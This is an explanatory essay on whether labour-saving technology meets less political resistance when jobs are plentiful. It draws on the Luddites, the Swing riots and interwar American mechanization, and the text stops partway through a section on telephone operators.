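# Labour-market conditions when automation arrives and the strength of the political backlash

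## The claim and how it can be tested

Labour-saving technology is any machine, program or method that lets an employer produce the same output with fewer hours of work. Examples include threshing machines, shipping containers, cash machines, industrial robots and many uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Such technology has tended to make societies richer over the long run, but it also takes away some people's jobs, or the main tasks of those jobs, which economists call displacement. Displaced workers have reacted very differently from case to case. Some found other work and protested little, while others burned barns, went on strike, voted for parties that promised to reverse the change, or pressed legislators to tax or ban the new method.

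Timing may explain part of the difference. The claim is that a labour-saving technology meets less resistance when it arrives while jobs are plentiful than when they are scarce. Arrival here means the period in which employers adopt the technology, which can come decades after its invention. Economists call a labour market tight when workers are scarce relative to jobs, and slack when there are many jobless people for each opening. The usual measure of tightness is the unemployment rate. Another is the number of unemployed people per vacancy, which in the United States was 6.5 in 2009 and 0.5 in early 2022, according to *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity* (Pezold, Jäger and Nüß, 2023).

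If the claim is right, governments that want a technology to spread will face less opposition during a boom, and campaigners who want to restrict it may have to wait for a recession.

### What a lost job costs in good times and bad

The reasoning starts from what displaced workers can do next. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a worsening situation for something better (exit) and staying to protest (voice). Protest takes time and can end in dismissal or prison, so someone with a decent job offer nearby has little reason to risk it. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses this distinction to explain why threshing machines were accompanied by fewer riots in parts of England near industrial towns.

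In an invented example, two workers each earn $1,000 a week until a machine takes over their work. One lives where jobs are plentiful and has a 10% chance each week of finding a new one. The other lives where jobs are scarce and has a 2.5% chance. With a constant weekly chance *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* weeks, so they can expect to be out of work for 10 and 40 weeks and lose $10,000 and $40,000 in wages. If both then take jobs paying 10% less and the gap lasts five years, each loses another $26,000 ($100 a week for 260 weeks). Leaving out unemployment benefits, the totals are about $36,000 and $66,000, so the worker in the slack market loses nearly twice as much.

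Real workers lose more than the invented ones, though the ratio between losses at high and low unemployment is about the same. Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) used Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 to compare American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their old pay over the next two decades, and men laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. The invented workers lose only 0.7 and 1.3 years, partly because their pay recovers after five years. Ten to twenty years after real layoffs, men who lost their jobs in expansions still earned about 10% less than their peers, and men who lost them in recessions earned 15 to 20% less.

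These figures cover only men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years in the job and worked for firms with 50 or more employees that shed at least 30% of their staff. The comparison does not separate jobs lost to a machine from jobs lost to a competitor or a fall in demand. The unemployment rate in the year of the layoff accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between years in men's short-run losses. But workers seem to be aware of the pattern. In the polls that Davis and von Wachter examined, fear of losing a job rose and fell quite closely with the state of the job market. This matters because people protest over the losses they expect.

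A boom reduces the harm from automation but does not eliminate it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate and includes a parameter for the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs, transfers or other sources. Its historical benchmark for that share is consistently below one.

Workers who lose their jobs can lose more than money. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest put purpose, companionship or status first. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary, though the question was hypothetical and people might act differently if the offer were real. Workers who cared about more than pay also showed the steepest rise in political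 pessimism when they expected AI to harm their industry. A new job at similar wages may not resolve their grievance, so a tight labour market may reduce the backlash less than the dollar figures suggest.

### Two rival arguments

A worker who would lose the $66,000 in the example has a strong reason to resist the machine, and just as strong a reason not to get fired for resisting it. Whether the worker resists probably depends on whether keeping quiet would save the job. A worker in a plant that plans to cut one job in ten has much more to lose by resisting than one whose whole trade is disappearing.

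The leverage argument contradicts the claim. In a tight labour market, dismissal is less of a threat and replacements are harder to find, so workers gain bargaining leverage, the power to impose costs on an employer. The economist Michał Kalecki wrote in 1943 that under full employment "the 'sack' would cease to play its role as a disciplinary measure", and he expected more strikes as a result. By this argument, resistance to technology might rise in good times, at least where workers can act together.

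The evidence on strikes is split. Petach (2024), in *Assessing the Political Aspects of Full Employment*, compared American states month by month from 1993 to 2023. One extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 14% fewer stoppages of 1,000 or more workers, and a state's entry into recession was associated with 40 to 60% fewer. Pezold and colleagues used decades of data on states and counties to isolate changes in labour-market tightness that came from outside the workplace, and found no systematic effect on union membership, union elections or strikes. In a sample of more than 5,000 American workers, they also told a random subset the actual odds that people like them would find a new job within three months of a layoff. Workers who became more optimistic were slightly more willing to vote for a union. A change in beliefs as large as that between the bottom and top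 of a business cycle raised support by about one percentage point.

Their own national series does show large strikes dipping in 2009 and 2020 and rebounding afterwards. So strikes and tight labour markets tend to go together in the United States, but it is unclear how much of that link is causal and how much of the strike activity concerns technology. By a Cornell University count, 539,000 American workers struck in 2023. Their top demands were better pay, improved health and safety, and more staff, according to Axios' *The number of striking U.S. workers more than doubled in 2023* (2024). Strikes can therefore become more common without workers making demands about machines.

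The misplaced-blame argument accepts the pattern in the claim but disputes the reason for it. It holds that people lose jobs in a slump because customers spend less, and that people wrongly blame machines. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observed that worries about technology have often appeared when growth was weak. In the Depression the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that "our present unemployment has little to do with machines". Mokyr and colleagues argue that after the recession of 2007 to 2009 many people again blamed technology when weak demand was the more plausible explanation.

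Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by labour-saving technology rather than by weak demand. In *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) used a large collection of digitized books to show that the phrase came into frequent use in the 1920s and the Depression. They also read 153 articles in leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some economists use the term when a single occupation loses its work, while others use it only when the national unemployment rate rises. Typesetters losing their jobs would therefore count as technological unemployment under the first definition but not, by itself, under the second.

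A simple equation separates the three positions. Let *B* be the amount of backlash in a place, *A* the extent to which employers there have adopted the technology, and *T* how tight the labour market is:

*B* = *a* + *b*·*A* + *c*·*T* + *d*·(*A* × *T*)

The coefficient *c* is the effect of tightness on unrest regardless of technology. The claim is that *d*, the amount by which tightness changes the effect of adoption, is negative. If leverage dominates, *d* is positive, at least for strikes. If misplaced blame is the only mechanism, *c* is negative and *d* is close to zero, because people turn against machines in a slump whether or not machines took their jobs. Misplaced blame could also delay the backlash, so that people accept a technology when employers install it in a boom but turn against it in the next recession.

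### Which job market, and which kind of resistance

National unemployment can be a poor guide to a displaced worker's prospects. Displaced workers look for jobs within travelling distance, and usually ones that use the same skills, so local and occupational tightness may matter more. Earlier research that Davis and von Wachter reviewed found that workers displaced in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s lost more than half their earnings in the near term, but that those in counties with low unemployment and growing employment did markedly better. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes much of the extra cost of losing a job in a slump to employers raising their hiring standards within skilled occupations, which pushes some experienced people out of their line of work altogether. A technology aimed at one occupation could have a similar effect in a boom, so that the workers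 it replaces might find nobody hiring them even with national unemployment at 4%.

Backlash here means organized or electoral resistance that seeks to stop, slow, tax or punish a technology or those who deploy it. Unease in opinion polls alone does not count. Different kinds of backlash need not rise and fall together.

The claim is most likely to hold for violence, such as arson and machine-breaking, because it carries the heaviest penalties and so should appeal mainly to people with few other options. Strikes, and the contract limits that unions win through them, depend on bargaining power, so a strong job market may increase them. Voting takes little effort and is secret, so neither fear of dismissal nor bargaining power should matter much. Migration may still affect election results, because people who move away for work no longer vote in their old town, and those who stay behind in a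 declining town may be the angriest.

Laws are the slowest form of backlash, and a statute passed in a slump may deal with machines that employers bought in the preceding boom. Laws can also come early. Most research on the politics of automation assumes that conflict starts after workers have lost something and centres on compensation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that conflict can begin sooner, when an algorithm monitors a worker's tasks or an employer compares the cost of that worker's output with the cost of an automated alternative. In those cases, the unemployment rate at the time of adoption may matter less than the claim implies.

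### Employers choose the date

Comparing the number of protests against technologies adopted in booms and in slumps would not be a clean test, because employers consider the job market when deciding when to automate. When workers are scarce and wages rise, a machine may fill posts that nobody applied for. Protest is then low because few people lost their jobs, not because displaced workers found other jobs. Recessions also change the timing of automation, as later evidence shows. Employers may hold back where they expect resistance, so the comparison would miss some of the resistance a technology would have met. And a machine that removes many jobs at once makes the local job market slack.

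Researchers deal with part of this problem by using an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but has no other route to the outcome. Caprettini and Voth, for instance, used soil, because early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The researcher first predicts each place's adoption from the instrument alone, then checks whether places with higher predicted adoption had more unrest. A farmer's fear of riots does not change the soil, so that fear does not affect the comparison. But the result would be wrong if soil were linked to unrest in some other way, for example if clay parishes were also poorer and poverty caused riots, and no calculation can fully rule that out.

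Studies of robots and imports mostly rely on a shift-share measure of exposure, that is, of how strongly a place is affected. It combines national changes in each industry (the shifts) with each place's mix of industries (the shares):

exposure of place *i* = *s*₁·*g*₁ + *s*₂·*g*₂ + …

where *s*₁ is the fraction of the place's workers in industry 1 and *g*₁ is the national change in that industry. Take two invented towns. Nationally, imports per worker rise by $10,000 in furniture and by $1,000 in food processing. The first town has 30% of its workers in furniture and 10% in food, so its exposure is $3,100 per worker. The second has 5% in furniture and 35% in food, and its exposure is $850. Both have the same amount of industry, and one takes more than three times the shock.

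Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, explain the method through a study of Chinese imports by Autor, Dorn and Hanson. American imports might rise in an industry because American factories were already failing, so they built their instrument from the growth of Chinese imports in other countries. Such an instrument can be valid if the shifts are as good as random across many industries, even if the towns differ in many respects. It can also be valid if the shares are as good as random, meaning that towns with different industries would have followed the same path without the shock. When the shifts cover only manufacturing, a town can score high just for having many factories, so a careful study has to compare places with equally large manufacturing sectors.

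Both tools isolate the effect of adoption, *b* in the equation. The claim is about *d*, and estimating *d* properly also requires labour-market tightness to vary for reasons unrelated to protest. Few studies meet this requirement. One design that Pezold and colleagues used shows how a study might do so. It predicts future labour scarcity from the ages of local residents, and the number of people about to retire in a county has little to do with what its employers are installing.

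For most historical episodes no such data exist, and the best available method is a consistent comparison of cases. That takes the same facts about each one:

- **Conditions at adoption.** Unemployment, or the nearest thing to it on record, in the years when employers actually installed the technology. The year of invention does not count.
- **Local alternatives.** What other work displaced people could reach, and what it paid.
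- **Workers' organization.** Whether they had a union or something like one, and whether they could halt production.
- **Form and outcome of resistance.** Whether people turned to violence, strikes, votes or laws, when they did so, and whether they stopped the technology, slowed it, won compensation or got nothing.

The comparison should also include cases where automation met little opposition. Historians write more about riots than about these cases, and a collection of only famous conflicts could not show whether a strong labour market prevents conflict.

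## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1834

English workers broke machines in large numbers in 1811 and 1812, and again in 1816, 1822, 1826 and 1830, all bad years for the economy. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, ties the outbreaks of 1811 and 1826 to financial crises and those of 1816 and 1830 to depressions, and he calls 1822 the lowest point of the farm slump that followed the Napoleonic Wars. Nobody recorded a national unemployment rate, so historians judge the job market from wages, food prices and the state of trade. On that evidence, the timing fits well with the claim that backlash is stronger when the job market is weak. It is less clear that the workers objected to the machines themselves, since many of those they attacked had been running for years.

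### The Luddites

The Luddites took their name from a Ned Lud who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Their campaign began in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade, where knitters worked in villages and small shops on frames that many of them rented from merchants called hosiers. The frame had been invented about two centuries earlier. In February 1811 knitters at Arnold removed the jack-wires from a number of frames and left the wires in churches to put pressure on the hosiers. They wanted fair piece rates and an end both to payment in goods and to the hiring of people who had served no apprenticeship. The hosiers did not give way, and on the night of 11 March a crowd broke about 60 frames.

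Two weeks later a public meeting promised to restore the old rates, and the attacks became less frequent. They increased again in the autumn, when trade had worsened and more hosiers were using wide frames, on which lower-paid women could make low-quality stockings. On 10 November one man in a crowd at Bulwell was shot dead, but the rest forced their way into a hosier's house and destroyed all his wide frames, leaving the standard ones intact.

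Britain had by then been at war with France for most of two decades. Napoleon's blockade and a quarrel with the United States had closed many export markets, and food was scarce and expensive. Lancashire cotton weavers had won a 20% pay rise by striking, then lost it when trade stagnated in late 1810.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that the Midlands attacks were a bargaining technique and had little to do with hostility to machinery. Knitters were scattered across dozens of villages and had no strike fund, so they could not easily stop work together or keep out strikebreakers. A broken frame stopped production even if the neighbours kept working. If Hobsbawm is right, machine-breaking was partly a substitute for the strike. This is a second reason, besides the lack of other jobs, to expect more machine-breaking in a slump. Strikes are weakest when employers can easily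 find replacements, while sabotage works about as well in bad times as in good.

In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. Croppers, the skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, began destroying shearing frames near Huddersfield in February 1812. Within a fortnight of reaching Leeds, they had broken most of the frames that were not in the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. Two Luddites died in an attack on a guarded mill at Rawfolds in April, and others then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, crowds mixed attacks on power looms with food riots. One group that rioted over food in Macclesfield on 13 April attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley the next day and later broke its looms. The government made frame-breaking a capital crime and deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal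 and Spain in 1808.

Mokyr and colleagues think that writers have greatly exaggerated the part that fear of machines played in the riots. They compare the riots to Occupy Wall Street, a movement with many causes and unclear goals, and argue that the main complaint against factories was bad work rather than too little work. They make an exception for the Yorkshire croppers. Griffin similarly thinks workers seldom attacked a machine because it was new. They attacked when a slump set in, or when employers began using the machine differently, as with the wide frames.

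A national measure of labour-market tightness could also be misleading in the Luddite years. In 1809 the army, militia and navy held about 441,000 men, nearly 15% of the prime-age men of England and Wales, according to the economist Bruno Caprettini's Broadstreet blog post *Where have all the workers gone?* Labour was scarce by that count, but the knitters and weavers depended on markets that the war had closed, and a shortage of men elsewhere did not bring back their orders.

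### Peace, slump and the power looms

The wartime shortage of men led employers to mechanize. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, found that employers adopted more labour-saving machines in places that lost more men to the armed forces. To check that the shortage was the cause, they used differences in naval recruitment that arose from how easily warships could reach the coast. The shortage did not speed up the spread of technologies that saved no labour.

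Peace reversed the conditions under which farmers had bought the machines. Nearly a third of a million soldiers came home in 1816 and 1817, as the prices of farm and manufactured goods collapsed. In April 1816 labourers in Essex and Suffolk destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from straw and husks, and mole ploughs, which farmers used to cut field drains cheaply. Protesters in the market towns then demanded cheaper flour and wages of at least two shillings a day.

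Machine-breaking returned to Norfolk and Suffolk in early 1822, and machine-breakers destroyed at least 20 machines in four days in March. Food prices were much lower and steadier than in 1816, but wages had fallen further, poor relief was less generous, work was harder to find and threshing machines were more common. Expensive food may explain much of the unrest in 1816 but cannot explain the unrest in 1822, whereas work was scarce in both years.

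In April 1826 crowds in Accrington, Blackburn and nearby towns broke about 1,000 power looms in three days. Handloom weavers had long been short of work, and the factory looms were taking what remained. Some employers had also opposed the looms, including merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale who passed resolutions against them a few years earlier. This opposition did not save the handloom weavers' trade. According to Mokyr and colleagues, factories quickly wiped it out after 1815, a painful change that was mostly over within a generation.

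Hobsbawm attributes such failures to timing. Employers mostly introduced machines while trade was growing, when displaced workers could find other work, so opposition never gathered strength. By the next slump the mills had already recruited new workers for the machines, and "the strategic moment for opposing the new devices was past". On this account, a boom reduces resistance when machines are adopted, but some of the anger emerges later, when it can achieve little.

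An earlier episode in cotton spinning supports his view. Workers around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first spinning jennies in 1768 and 1769, but they soon tolerated the machines because the fast-growing cotton industry hired the people the jennies displaced. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s.

The Wiltshire shearmen, who did the same kind of work as the Yorkshire croppers, do not fit the pattern so neatly. In 1802 they opposed gig mills and shearing frames, which mechanized the finishing of cloth, by striking, burning barns and hayricks, and attacking mills. Many clothiers then did without the machines for several years. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that "in time of War there was no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge", and complained that the number was now growing every day. Clothiers thus avoided the machines while men were scarce and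 adopted them once men were plentiful, as the leverage argument would predict. Hobsbawm attributes the shearmen's strength to skill and organization, which gave them a good deal of control over who could work in the trade, whereas farm labourers had no such control.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The largest outbreak took place on farms. Threshing by hand, which meant beating the grain loose with a flail, supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and adoption sped up only after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Farmers could also run it with women and boys, so the men it displaced did not get the job of operating it.

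On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men broke a machine at Wingmore, a hamlet in Kent, after warning local farmers to stop using theirs. The gang grew over the following month. When its members came to trial, the court's clerical magistrates feared reprisals, and the court sentenced the men to four days in gaol when it could have transported them for seven years. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication. Threatening letters signed "Swing" began to appear, and by 1832 rioters in 45 counties had carried out more than 3,000 attacks, including arson, looting and assaults on officials. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

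The rioters also demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, and in parts of Hampshire with few threshing machines they wrecked workhouses instead. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolution in France and Belgium had arrived that summer. Mokyr and colleagues argue that the riots were aimed as much at cheap Irish migrant labour as at machines.

Caprettini and Voth tried to measure how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements that mentioned the machines, mostly farm sales and makers' lists of customers, covering 466 parishes. They added machines listed in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys, then matched these records to a list of riots drawn from court records and newspapers, for a total of 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes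 with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

That comparison could mislead if machines were more common in places already prone to unrest. Caprettini and Voth controlled for population density, the share of farm workers, distance to the first riots and other local conditions, and found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots. They also found that parishes entirely on light soil had about twice as many machines as those entirely on heavy clay, and about twice as many riots. Clay parishes were similar to the others in poor relief per head, occupations and, most importantly, unrest before 1830. When Caprettini and Voth used only the part of adoption that soil predicts, the estimate rose to between 6.4 and 6.6 extra riots per machine.

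To explain why the estimate rises from about 0.4 to 6.4 riots per recorded machine, Caprettini and Voth point to farmers who avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, and to the many machines missing from their records. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had an advertisement for one. Each recorded machine therefore represents several real ones, so the effect of a single real machine must be much smaller than 6.4 riots.

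Even so, the estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine looks too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so the estimate implies about 0.4 machine-caused riots per parish, more than the 0.31 riots of every kind that took place. The margin of error is also wide, from roughly 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine. The soil results are good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, but poor evidence of how many.

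The machines also put people out of work. Using returns printed in the Poor Law Report of 1834, Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% in parishes where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures are probably mislabelled and show how many points higher unemployment was in winter than in summer, since the article's summary table gives average rates of 12.8% in winter and 6.7% in summer, with an average gap of 5.5 points. Either way, the two groups differ by about two points, and only in winter, when labourers would have been threshing.

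### What nearby jobs did, and what they cannot show

The result most relevant to the claim about timing comes from splitting the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. Having a machine was associated with significantly more riots in the farther half, while the effect in the nearer half was about one-third as large, though still above zero. Caprettini and Voth interpret this as workers leaving instead of protesting.

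Enclosure turned common land, where labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep, into private farmland. Machines also had a markedly larger effect on riots in parishes in districts where landowners had enclosed more of the commons before 1820, presumably because families there had less to live on besides wages.

Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. Soil predicts adoption reasonably well across all parishes but poorly within each half. Researchers usually measure the strength of such a prediction with the F-statistic, which they generally want above about 10. It is 15.9 to 17.7 in the full sample, but only 2.3 in the parishes near manufacturing towns and 2.6 in the heavily enclosed ones. An instrument that weak gives unreliable estimates, so the split results rest on ordinary correlations. Those could be misleading, because farmers may have held back from adopting machines where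 they expected riots.

Distance to a manufacturing centre is also a rough proxy for the supply of jobs. Parishes within about 74 kilometres of a centre counted as near, so workers there could move to a centre but not necessarily walk to one each day. The centres were mainly in Lancashire, Cheshire, Yorkshire, Warwickshire and Middlesex, and parishes close to them may have differed from the arable south in wages, farming and custom as well as in job openings. Norfolk also had a listed centre, although Griffin describes East Anglia's cloth trade as in long-term decline. If some of the listed centres had few jobs to offer, the true effect of nearby work could be larger than the estimate.

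If the result is right, the same kind of machine, in the same three years, led to fewer riots where displaced people could find work elsewhere. This suggests that *d* in the previous section's equation is negative across places. It is not direct evidence about the national economic cycle, because every parish in the data faced the same national economy in 1830. Estimating the effect of a boom would require following the same parishes through good years and bad ones.

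A pattern found by comparing places plausibly also holds between years, but it may not. A labourer in Cheshire could go to Manchester because Manchester was growing faster than the surrounding countryside. In a national boom, farm wages would rise too, which would help labourers who stayed put but also give farmers another reason to buy machines.

Griffin notes that the attacks in West Sussex came nearly 40 years after a farm at Bignor installed the district's first threshing mill. In many parishes farmers had used the machines for decades without collective opposition. By 1830 the demand for labour had changed, but so had the weather and the news from France, and the court in Kent had passed its lenient sentence. No study has separated the effects of these changes.

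### What followed the riots

Troops and special constables had broken up most of the riots in the southern counties by the end of November 1830, and the courts punished rioters severely. Caprettini and Voth count 252 death sentences. Griffin counts 227 at the special commissions the government set up in five counties, where judges spared all but five of the condemned. Across the country, courts hanged 19 people, imprisoned 644 and transported 505 to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania.

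Even so, the labourers won more from the machines' owners than the Luddites or the power-loom breakers had. The wage rises granted in the panic soon disappeared, but threshing machines did not come back into general use in many districts until the early 1840s. Griffin regards this delay as Swing's greatest success, and Hobsbawm thought the wrecking of 1830 was probably the most effective machine-breaking of all. Mokyr and colleagues count it among the few cases in which political action slowed mechanization.

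Part of the reason may be that many farmers did not much want the machines. Some left them out in the open for the crowd to destroy, and small farmers resented the advantage that threshers gave to large ones. Flail threshing was also cheap because so many men were unemployed, and the parish had to support idle labourers anyway. A slump that provokes attacks on a machine can also weaken the employer's case for replacing the machine. Hobsbawm's account of the lost "strategic moment" leaves out this possibility.

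Caprettini and Voth dropped a broader claim about lasting damage to innovation. When they first circulated their work in January 2017, the abstract stated that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. The sentence was still in the abstract of their discussion paper, last revised in October 2019. Their December 2019 draft replaced it with the finding on enclosures, and the article published in 2020 does not make the claim. The omission does not refute the claim, and a short journal article leaves little room for additional results. But the published article does not provide evidence that riots held back invention, because the evidence for a slowdown concerns only threshing machines.

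Parliament did nothing to restrict machines. When some magistrates recommended that farmers stop using threshers, Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, rebuked them, writing that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property. The Swing riots may, however, have helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which redistributed seats and widened the vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. The riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and supporters of parliamentary reform did better in 1831 where there had been more violence nearby. The House of Commons elected that year passed the Act.

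The size of this effect is disputed. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, observes that the conclusion depends on instrumented estimates two to five times larger than the ordinary ones. He argues that this gap is a statistical artifact of assuming that the effect of riots is linear and the same in every constituency. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of the Commons vote on the reform bill of 22 March 1831, also gives weight to peaceful agitation, mass support for reform and the political interests of members. Riots were probably one influence among several. Farm labourers did not gain the vote in 1832, and most did not get it until 1884.

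The welfare system also changed, but in the opposite direction to what the rioters had asked for. Poor relief had been under strain for years, so it is hard to say how much the riots contributed. A royal commission appointed in 1832 gathered evidence from parishes across the country, and the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 sought to end payments to able-bodied people outside the workhouse. Voth drew a different lesson from Swing in *Kill the machines* (American Economic Association, 2020), arguing that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a country needs a welfare system that keeps the losers from losing too much.

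## American mechanization from the 1920s boom to the war economy

The evidence from the Swing riots compares places at a single point in the economic cycle. In the United States between 1920 and 1945, employers kept installing much the same kinds of machine while the job market went from boom to depression to wartime labour shortage. Standard historical estimates put unemployment at about 3% in 1929, 25% in 1933 and just over 1% in 1944. The comparison is imperfect because the party in power changed in 1933 and union law changed in 1935, but few other episodes come as close to varying the economy while holding the country and its machines constant.

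### From too few workers to too many

Congress restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924. Net immigration was 4.6 million in the seven years to June 1914 but only 2.3 million in the first eight years under the new quotas. Jerome (1934), in *Mechanization in Industry*, recalled that some people wondered who would "dig the ditches, mine the coal", and others answered that machines would. In 1923 the National Research Council asked the National Bureau of Economic Research to study immigration and the labour supply, and from 1924 Jerome's team inspected factories to see how far machines could replace the missing immigrants.

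While the team was still at work, the worry reversed. Output per factory worker rose by 43% between 1919 and 1929, or 3.8% a year, compared with 1.7% a year between 1899 and 1914. Earlier, production had grown fast enough that factories still needed more workers. Between 1909 and 1919, factory production rose by 85% and factory employment by 38%, according to testimony in the congressional hearings *Unemployment in the United States*. In the 1920s production kept rising but factory employment did not. Jerome abandoned the immigration question and studied the effects of machines instead.

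*Victims of the Machine*, an unsigned essay published in The New Republic in October 1927, two years before the crash, put factory employment at about 10% below its 1919 level. It could not explain where the missing workers had gone, since railways, mines and farms were also cutting jobs and the country had no reliable unemployment figures.

Unions had by then officially stopped opposing machines. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main union federation, asked for wages to rise with productivity. According to the essay, a few powerful unions had won more than that. Their employers were not allowed to cut the pay of a worker who moved to a new machine or to install machines so fast that they caused marked unemployment, and they paid into a fund for those who lost their jobs anyway. The New Republic called for public job exchanges and unemployment insurance for everyone else, but not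 for government restrictions on machines.

Displaced workers had reason to want help even in the boom. National unemployment was low in 1928, but the job market was slack for people leaving a factory. The *Unemployment in the United States* hearings also cite a survey of workers laid off by factories in three American cities that year. Among those who found work, only 11.5% did so within a month, more than 60% took over three months, and 32% took at least six months.

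The boom still hid much of the effect of machines. Jerome distinguished actual displacement, in which a machine shrinks the crew, from "constructive" displacement, which also counts the extra people an employer would have needed to produce the higher output by the old method. His team recorded 356 labour-saving changes, which together cut crews by 5,572. Nearly two-thirds of the changes removed fewer than 10 men each. Constructive displacement was about 8,600. The difference of roughly 3,000 consists of jobs that employers never created, so no one was dismissed from them. If output had stayed flat, the new methods would have needed even smaller crews, and the plants would have cut more than 5,572 jobs. Timing can therefore matter regardless of how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, because a machine displaces fewer people in a growing industry.

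### What people demanded in the Depression

Alexopoulos and Cohen (2009), in *The Media is the Measure*, found that 13 New York Times articles used the phrase "technological unemployment" in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s. The phrase was new in the 1920s, which could explain some of the increase, but related search terms followed the same pattern. These counts measure alarm rather than backlash, so what people tried to do about machines matters more.

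Few union leaders tried to stop mechanization. The labour chapter of *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (Bix 2000), a history of the American debate over technological unemployment, is titled "No power on earth can stop improved machinery". The AFL wanted to share out the remaining work through a 30-hour week, and in April 1933 the Senate passed a 30-hour bill by 53 votes to 30. The Roosevelt administration thought the bill too rigid and proposed the National Industrial Recovery Act instead.

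Section 206 of that Act did restrict machines, requiring that on federally funded construction "the maximum of human labor shall be used in lieu of machinery" wherever this was practicable and economically sound. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Bix describes residents who were furious that the builder of a public road used $75,000 worth of machines and a crew of eight, while a similar project nearby employed forty men with shovels.

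The Act also let industries write codes of competition with the force of law. The first code, for cotton textiles, barred mills from running their machinery for more than two 40-hour shifts a week. The main purpose of this limit was to stop mills from producing more cloth than they could sell, and owners supported it for that reason. The Supreme Court struck the codes down in 1935. Some reformers wanted to tax labour-saving machines, but Congress never did.

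The federal government also held inquiries. In August 1930 President Hoover appointed a committee to advise him on employment statistics, which The New Republic had complained were lacking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the committee's findings in 1931 as the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics*, which included a memorandum on technological unemployment by Ewan Clague, the economist who expected machines to eliminate jobs faster than new ones were created. *Unemployment in the United States* records that witnesses before Congress asked for a national employment service with both labour and industry represented, and named workers displaced by technology among those who needed special help. In 1935 Harry Hopkins, who ran the Works Progress Administration, the main federal jobs programme, set up the National Research Project to study how new techniques had affected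 employment. According to Alexopoulos and Cohen, the project's sponsors were already convinced that machines were to blame.

Mass unemployment produced demands that the boom had not, and some of them became law, but the laws mostly dealt with the consequences of job loss. Outside public works and the short-lived codes, private employers remained free to buy whatever machines they liked. These measures were mild given how bad the job market was, which counts against a simple version of the claim in which more unemployment means more resistance to the technology itself.

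### The telephone exchange

Telephone operators are a useful case to study in detail because one large company replaced them with one kind of machine, city by city, in both strong and weak economies. An operator connected each local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With a dial telephone, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the caller to the right line.

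Inventors had developed automatic switching by the 1890s, but the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) began adopting it only in 1919. Its managers had thought that human operators gave better service and that dialling put too much of the work on the customer, according to the Richmond Fed. They changed their minds because the network was growing. Each new subscriber could be connected to every existing one, so the work of connecting calls by hand grew faster than the number of subscribers. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half its workforce.

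Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced the switch to dial through company records and thousands of local newspaper articles. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the company usually converted all subscribers at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Preparations took two or three years, and the changeover took a few minutes. Afterwards, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%.

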